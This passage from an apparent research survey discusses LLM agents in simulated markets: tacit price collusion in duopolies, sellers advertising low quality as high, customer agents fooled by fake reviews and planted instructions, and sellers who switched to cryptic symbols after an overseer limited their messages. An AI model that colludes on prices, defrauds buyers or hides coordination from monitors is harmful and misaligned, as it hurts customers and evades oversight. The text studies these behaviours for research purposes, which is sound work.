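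These results make it harder to interpret high prices as collusion. GPT-5.4 mini's average price stayed between $2.13 and $2.33, always above the competitive level, although its sellers had no way to make an agreement in words. Over 90% of the sellers' improvements were one cent, while nearly 40% of the buyers' were more than 25 cents, so impatient buyers may account for the high price. Agrawal and colleagues treat one-cent price cuts as a possible signal between cooperating sellers, but such cuts were routine in this market, so they are ambiguous too. A study of collusion therefore needs to measure how the same models behave when they have no opportunity to coordinate, as well as compare their prices with theory.

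### Two firms that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer use a simpler market in which two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, over and over again. Code plays the customers. Leaving out a factor that only changes the currency unit, firm i sells

qᵢ = β · exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

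Here pᵢ is the firm's price and aᵢ is the appeal of its product. The term with a₀ stands for customers who buy from neither firm, and β is the number of potential customers. When μ is small, customers see the products as nearly identical and switch easily. In the main experiment, a₁ = a₂ = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and β = 100. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm's profit is (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ.

The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of prices from which neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly benchmark is the price that one owner of both firms would charge. With *s* for each firm's share of the 100 customers, the two prices satisfy

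p(Nash) = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s) and p(monopoly) = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s)

The single owner charges more because customers who switch from one product to the other still buy from the same owner. Solving the equations gives prices of 1.473 for separate owners and 1.925 for a single owner (Garra, 2026, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*). The demand formula then gives the following profits.

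| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

Both firms earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, but either can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Customers do worse at the monopoly price, where about 27% buy nothing, compared with 6% at the competitive price. High prices can last if each firm expects the other to respond to a price cut with a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion because the firms don't have to make an agreement.

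In the main experiment, both agents ran on GPT-4. They saw the prices of the last 100 periods and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves. They did not know the demand formula and could not communicate with each other. Every prompt instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit. One version also warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the other encouraged risky exploration and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume.

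The researchers ran each version 21 times for 300 periods. Over the last 50 periods, both versions led to prices and profits above the competitive benchmark. With the warning about profitability, prices were much higher and total profits came close to the monopoly level. Some prices exceeded the monopoly price, which reduces the firms' joint profit, so part of the overpricing was probably a mistake. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

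Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as learning algorithms reaching prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to, so the prices are enough to establish it. To test whether fear of a price war contributed, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 4% of the monopoly mark-up. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Both tests erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure can't explain why the price rose in one and fell in the other. This is good evidence that the agents' written plans affected their prices, though the effect was small.

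Fish and colleagues' statistical evidence of punishment is weaker. With the warning about profitability, when one firm's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was about 1 cent lower in the next period. They consider this consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, but ordinary competition also makes firms follow each other's prices. Under the demand formula, a firm maximizing only its current profit would charge 1.66 if its rival charged 1.925, but 1.473 if its rival charged 1.473.

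Collusion can show up in which firms produce which goods, as well as in prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which language-model firms chose quantities of several goods and divided the markets between them without communicating directly.

### Three ways to lower the price

Garra repeated the duopoly experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and obtained a weaker result. With the warning about profitability, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. The wording of the prompt still affected prices, but the two prompts did not both lead to high prices as they had in the earlier experiment.

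The new runs also weaken the case that punishment keeps prices up. DeepSeek's agents responded more strongly to their rival's last price with the undercutting prompt, which produced the lower prices. If that response were the punishment keeping prices up, one would expect it to be stronger with the prompt that produced the higher prices.

To compare prices across conditions, Garra uses a collusion index:

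Δ = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. He then tried three interventions, running each prompt seven times.

- A sentence in the prompt warned that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market.
- Code deducted a penalty for sustained overcharging from the profits that the agents saw, without telling them why.
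- A third seller entered the market and charged a random price close to 1.473.

| Intervention | Δ, profitability prompt | Δ, undercutting prompt | Runs above Nash price, profitability prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty equals φ × X, where φ is a probability of detection that rises when prices stay high, and X is a running total of the firm's overcharges:

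Xₜ = 0.9 × Xₜ₋₁ + 0.15 × max(0, p − 1.473) × q

If both firms kept charging 1.925, X would settle at about 24.7 and φ at 0.66, giving a penalty of 16.3 per period. Each firm's profit would fall from 33.7 to 17.4, less than the 22.3 it could earn at the competitive price. The penalty could therefore lower prices without making the agents less willing to collude. The code can calculate the penalty exactly because it contains the competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

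Adding a third seller lowers the competitive benchmark price for the two language-model firms to 1.389. With the profitability prompt, they charged even less, 1.325 on average. Part of the drop in their prices is due to the added competition. The ranking of the interventions is tentative because there were only seven runs per condition and one model.

### Selling low quality as high quality

Fraud is easier to code than collusion when the program stores both what a seller delivers and what the seller advertises. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online marketplace with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. For each product, the seller chooses a true quality and an advertised quality, each high or low, and the program stores both. A sale is fraudulent if a low-quality product was advertised as high quality.

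Code fixes the prices, costs and values. It also stores the buyers' ratings, which can only be thumbs up or thumbs down. In one version of the market, sellers can attach a warrant to a product, which puts a deposit at risk. A buyer who received worse quality than advertised can pay $1 to challenge the warrant and collect the deposit. The agents' reasoning and any messages between sellers are free text.

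| What the seller does | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$4 |
| Does so with a warrant, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

The main comparison covers five ten-round runs of each version. An average of 46 out of 357 sales were fraudulent with ratings alone, compared with 14 out of 462 when warrants were available. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain from $776 to $1,485.

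Lei and colleagues conclude that agents exploit the weaknesses of rating systems, but the ledger shows that the agents committed far less fraud than would have been profitable. Every listed product sold, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Each round, a seller could afford either nine low-quality products, which earned $54 in profit if advertised as high quality, or four high-quality products, which earned $16 if advertised honestly. Ten sellers interested only in profit would have made 900 fraudulent sales in ten rounds. The agents made 46, perhaps because their prompt told them that good ratings could attract buyers.

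The warrants' effect is puzzling for the same reason. A dishonest seller could leave the warrant off, sell the product anyway and keep the full $6, so the deposit alone can't explain why fraud fell.

The paper's most striking figures come from interviews with the sellers rather than from their sales. In each round, the researchers asked sellers to choose between two answers to hypothetical questions. Every seller answered that it would switch to low quality in a final round, and 63% answered that they would reset their identity to escape bad reviews. The question about the final round did not specify whether the seller would advertise the product honestly, so the answer may not describe fraud as the code defines it.

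In another test, sellers received messages about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. These pressures existed only in the text, and the coded costs and prices stayed the same. With ratings alone, there were 7 to 10 fraudulent sales per run under the three pressures, fewer than in the main comparison. However, sellers could also communicate in these runs, so the drop cannot be attributed to the pressures. With warrants, fraudulent sales fell to 0 for the platform fees and 1 for the debt, but remained at 8 for the price war.

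### Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives agents more freedom in a larger market, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks questions in free text, and pays by giving the identifier of a structured offer. As in CoffeeBench, code never has to extract the terms of a sale from a conversation.

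The customer's gain from an order is

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of getting what the customer wants, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is twice the usual price of the requested items. If a meal usually costs $11, a suitable restaurant that charges $10 gives a gain of $12. One that lacks the live music the customer asked for gives a loss of $10, however pleasant the conversation was.

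When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. With an ordinary text search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. Because the program stores all the available options, it can measure these losses without relying on the customer's agent to assess its own choice.

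The researchers also tested manipulation by giving restaurants invented awards, fake reviews and instructions aimed at the customers' agents. Code can calculate what a customer lost by believing a false claim, but it can check whether the claim is false only if the designer has stored the truth.

### When a message is an agreement

Whether sellers have agreed to collude is harder to determine than whether a product matches its advertisement. In the double auction, one GPT-4.1 seller told the others, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now", which most readers would call a proposal to fix prices. After the overseer's limit took effect, sellers sent messages such as "wait", "~", "↓" or a thinking-face emoji. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that "~" could mean keeping prices the same and "↓" lowering them. Code can record who sent each message and what prices the sellers asked next, but not what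 the sender meant or how the others understood it.

The private reasoning doesn't make the sellers' intentions any clearer. Another seller planned to seem open to sharing information without signalling collusion, which could mean it was trying to follow the rules or to get around them. The language model that scored the reasoning was very consistent when it rated the same 500 rounds ten times, but the researchers did not compare its scores with human judgements. Models' denials are no more reliable. ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it would not lead them to collude with other sellers.

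A researcher can use code to test whether a message affected prices by branching the run just before the message and continuing it several times with and without it, much as Fish and colleagues replaced their agents' notes. If asks are lower without the message, it helped keep them up. Even then, the recipients might have treated it as news about demand rather than as a commitment to the other sellers.

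A designer could instead let sellers submit promises, such as a minimum ask for the next round, in a fixed format and have code check whether they keep them. That would make explicit cartels easy to count, but sellers could avoid making such promises and still coordinate through ordinary messages or their prices alone.

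## Whether results reflect the agents or the coded rules

Prices in a coded market depend on the trading rules as well as on the agents. If the market works badly, a researcher may blame the language models for a problem caused by the rules. In a simulation run in prose, the game master's mistakes could also be the cause.

### Five ways to run a market

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, measured how much the rules matter by changing them while keeping the agents and payoffs the same. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent can trade once per period. The best possible outcome is three trades, with a total gain of

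(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120

Code ran the market under one of five sets of rules:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer, and code matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers post prices, and each buyer chooses one seller or passes.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers post prices and sellers choose.
- In a continuous double auction, each agent gets one turn per period, in random order.
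- In bilateral bargaining, code pairs buyers with sellers at random. A pair trades if the buyer's only bid is at least as high as the seller's only ask.

Each model played ten markets of five periods under each set of rules. The table shows how much of the possible gain the traders achieved.

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
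| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Posted offer | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Posted bid | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

Average results differ by 32 percentage points between the best and worst rules, and by 24 between the best and worst models. In an analysis of variance on the 20 results, the rules account for about 32% of the variation, the model for 22%, and particular combinations of the two for 46%, although this last share includes some chance variation. Gemini was the best trader in the call market and the worst in the double auction, so testing it in only one of these markets would have been misleading.

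The rules also affected who benefited. Buyers received 84% of the gain when sellers posted the prices, but only 14% when buyers posted them.

Some of the losses come from the code itself. Random pairing often matches a keen buyer with an expensive seller. Even if every pair that could gain from a trade made one, the average total would be 101.25, or 84% of the maximum. Gemini's 81% in bilateral bargaining was therefore close to the limit, while Claude's 33% was far below it. In the posted-offer market, if all four buyers choose the cheapest seller, only one gets the good. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so they may be especially likely to choose the same seller.

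Code also corrected some of the agents' mistakes. It lowered any bid above the buyer's value, raised any ask below the seller's cost, and treated an unreadable reply as a pass. These corrections prevented senseless trades, but they also kept bad offers from affecting the efficiency score and made formatting errors look like cautious decisions to pass.

A slow server can have a similar effect if code replaces a late reply with a default action. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) checks for this by running up to 32 model calls at once instead of 4. No calls failed at either setting, so timeouts did not explain the results. The study also recommends logging errors, retries and default actions for each condition.

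Chupilkin's experiment is small, with a single set of values and costs, and its models are no longer current. Code ran all five markets, so the experiment can't show how much a prose game master would have changed the outcomes.

### A housing economy in two simulators

*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) runs similar scenarios in a coded simulator and in Concordia. Six agents, three experts and three novices, collect or trade wood, stone and iron. They earn money by building houses, trading houses and selling building skills.

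The coded version extends the AI-Economist, a simulator whose agents are neural networks that learn by trial and error. A central planner, also a neural network, sets taxes that pay for more raw materials. In the Concordia version, language models play the agents, and the game master sets the taxes.

Both versions compare three systems of government. In the first, each agent decides which materials its own taxes support. In the second, the agents vote and the government follows the result. In the third, the government decides. The game master counts the votes in the Concordia version, and code counts them in the other version.

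| Version | Measure | Leading system |
|---|---|---|
| Coded | Houses built compared with houses traded and skills sold | Agents vote |
| Concordia, game master favours equality | Amount of each activity | Government decides, slightly ahead for building and selling skills |
| Concordia, game master favours productivity | Amount of each activity | Each agent decides, ahead for all three activities |

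The agents took part in all three activities in both simulators, and Dizaji concludes that they partly understood the economy's implicit rules. But the voting system, which led in the coded version, did not lead in either Concordia version.

The two results may not conflict, because they measure different things. A village that builds 20 houses and trades 4 has a ratio of 5, while one that builds 40 and trades 20 has a ratio of 2 despite building more.

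Even with matching measures, the comparison could not show what caused a difference, because the agents, the government's aims and how the simulator worked out results all changed together. Dizaji ran each setting once, and the coded results average two runs in which the planner had different aims. The Concordia results also contained one hallucination. Dizaji describes the work as exploratory and says the findings need further testing.

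### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest kept the agents' language model the same and varied the program around it. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents, all running on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The teams could change how an agent used its memory, made calculations and prompted the model.

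The agents faced five kinds of situation in which people's interests partly conflict:

- Friends choose a pub.
- Merchants haggle over fruit.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Workers decide whether to strike.
- Reality-show contestants play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In some, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group. In others, the agent joined a group made up mostly of characters the organisers had designed.

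Scoring took four steps. The game master, a language model, ruled on the agents' actions. A reward model, also based on a language model, then scored the outcome using criteria specific to the scenario. Code rescaled this score to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest scores possible in that scenario. Finally, code compared the agents' results to calculate Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. The arithmetic in the last two steps is exact, but its input depends on two model judgements, and the paper gives no error rate for either.

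The average score was 0.426. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 15 of the 25 submissions beat the highest-scoring baseline agent. But in Smith and colleagues' statistical analysis, only five did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

The agents often adapted poorly to new settings. Several teams reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests they had tuned their agents to the practice set.

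The ranking also changed with new partners. The top five agents played a second round with one another and the rational agent. MegaMind, the first-round leader, came last, and the previously fourth-place agent won. Chance may explain part of the change, because the first-round gap between those two was only 24 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 53% for MegaMind.

The contest is weaker evidence of which social skills the agents lacked. Agents scored lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, but the organisers listed persuasion as required in every kind of situation except haggling. The difference could therefore come from anything that made haggling easier, including more generous rulings by the game master.

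### Missing harms and misleading rulings

Code kept the values and costs fixed, so Chupilkin could change the trading rules on their own. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that causes are much harder to isolate when researchers have to adjust a simulation by rewriting prompts, personas and memories. Contest participants had a related problem when the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through, which made earlier scores a poor guide.

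Coded measures miss harms that the designer did not include. Suppose two fishermen in GovSim threaten Luke until he stays at home. The code has no variable for threats. Because Luke catches nothing, the lake may stay fuller and the group's survival score may improve. Only the equality score would show any sign of a problem. In a prose world, Luke could report the threat or give in to it, and the game master could decide what followed.

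Prose also allows tactics the designer did not expect. One contest entrant built an agent that repeated its opponents' stated actions in altered form to confuse their reasoning. The game master also reads the agents' words, so a tactic like this could influence its rulings.

Another objection to coded worlds is that agents may recognise a textbook game and behave as they think the researcher expects. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 simulation studies. In its September 2026 version, six recent models identified the studies' aims from the instructions in 65% of cases. At least half of the models identified the aim in about 90% of studies on public goods and shared resources, 63% of market studies, and only one in eight studies of open-ended societies.

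These figures show that the models can recognise the experiments when asked, but not that they think about the aim while playing. Recognition depends more on how the prompt describes the game than on whether code computes the results. A designer could keep GovSim's arithmetic and replace the fishery with a less familiar story, though the new story might affect behaviour for other reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, notes that models respond to context, such as whether the other player is a diplomatic contact or a casual friend.

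With a prose game master, an error can look like the agents' behaviour. Suppose five fishermen take 10 tons each from a full lake of 100 tons, but the game master counts two of the catches twice and subtracts 70 tons instead of 50. The remaining 30 tons grow back to only 60. If everyone takes 10 tons again, the 10 tons left grow to 20. The lake is empty by the end of the third month, and the group appears greedy in the transcript. The game master's error started the collapse, although the agents also failed to cut their catches when they saw the lake held only 60 tons.

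*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports a similar problem in simulated business experiments, where one role can spoil the information the others receive. A simulation can also match human results for the wrong reason. The study recommends checking each role separately, and a game master needs this check as much as any agent. As a similar precaution, *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* puts its governance charters in the agents' memories and not in the game master's prompt, so the charters can't directly influence the game master's rulings, although the agents may still mention them.

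### The same agents under different game masters

A better test than Dizaji's would change the game master but not the agents or the scenario. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest replacing a Concordia agent's components to find out why the agent fails, and a researcher could do the same with the game master.

A fishery simulation would need three main versions, one with a prose game master, one with a validated game master and one with a fully coded game master. Unlike the coded game master, the prose one can make mistakes and can allow actions that the designer did not list. A fourth version would separate these two effects by having the prose game master accept only the actions that the code allows.

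| Game master | What computes the result | Unlisted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Model | Allowed |
| Prose with listed actions | Model | Rejected |
| Validated | Model, with checks by code | Allowed if the stored variables can represent them |
| Coded | Code | Rejected |

The agents would need identical prompts, starting memories and answer formats, such as a sentence plus a number of tons. All four game masters should report the catches and the stock in the same format, since a more dramatic description might change what the agents do next.

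The researcher would first give all four game masters the same saved states and actions. Because the agents' choices are fixed at this stage, any difference in the next state must come from the game master. For listed actions, the coded version supplies the correct answer, much as Liu and colleagues used real software to check models' predictions. The researcher would then continue the runs to see how the agents respond to the different rulings.

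If one model manages the lake better than another under every game master, the ranking probably reflects the agents. If the order changes, the result applies only to a particular combination of agents and game master, as with Gemini in Chupilkin's markets. If groups survive less often with the prose game master limited to listed actions than with the coded one, the prose game master's errors are the likely cause. A difference between the two prose versions would suggest that unlisted actions, such as threats, affect the results.

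The experiment would need many more runs than GovSim's usual five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 80% to 50%, a researcher would need about 39 runs of each version, or 468 runs in total across three agent models.

Even if all four versions agreed, the agents might behave differently outside the simulation. Repeating the test with an unfamiliar story and new partners would show whether the result depends on the fishery or the original group. To check whether the result holds in practice, the researcher would need records of the same models sharing a real resource, such as limited computing time.
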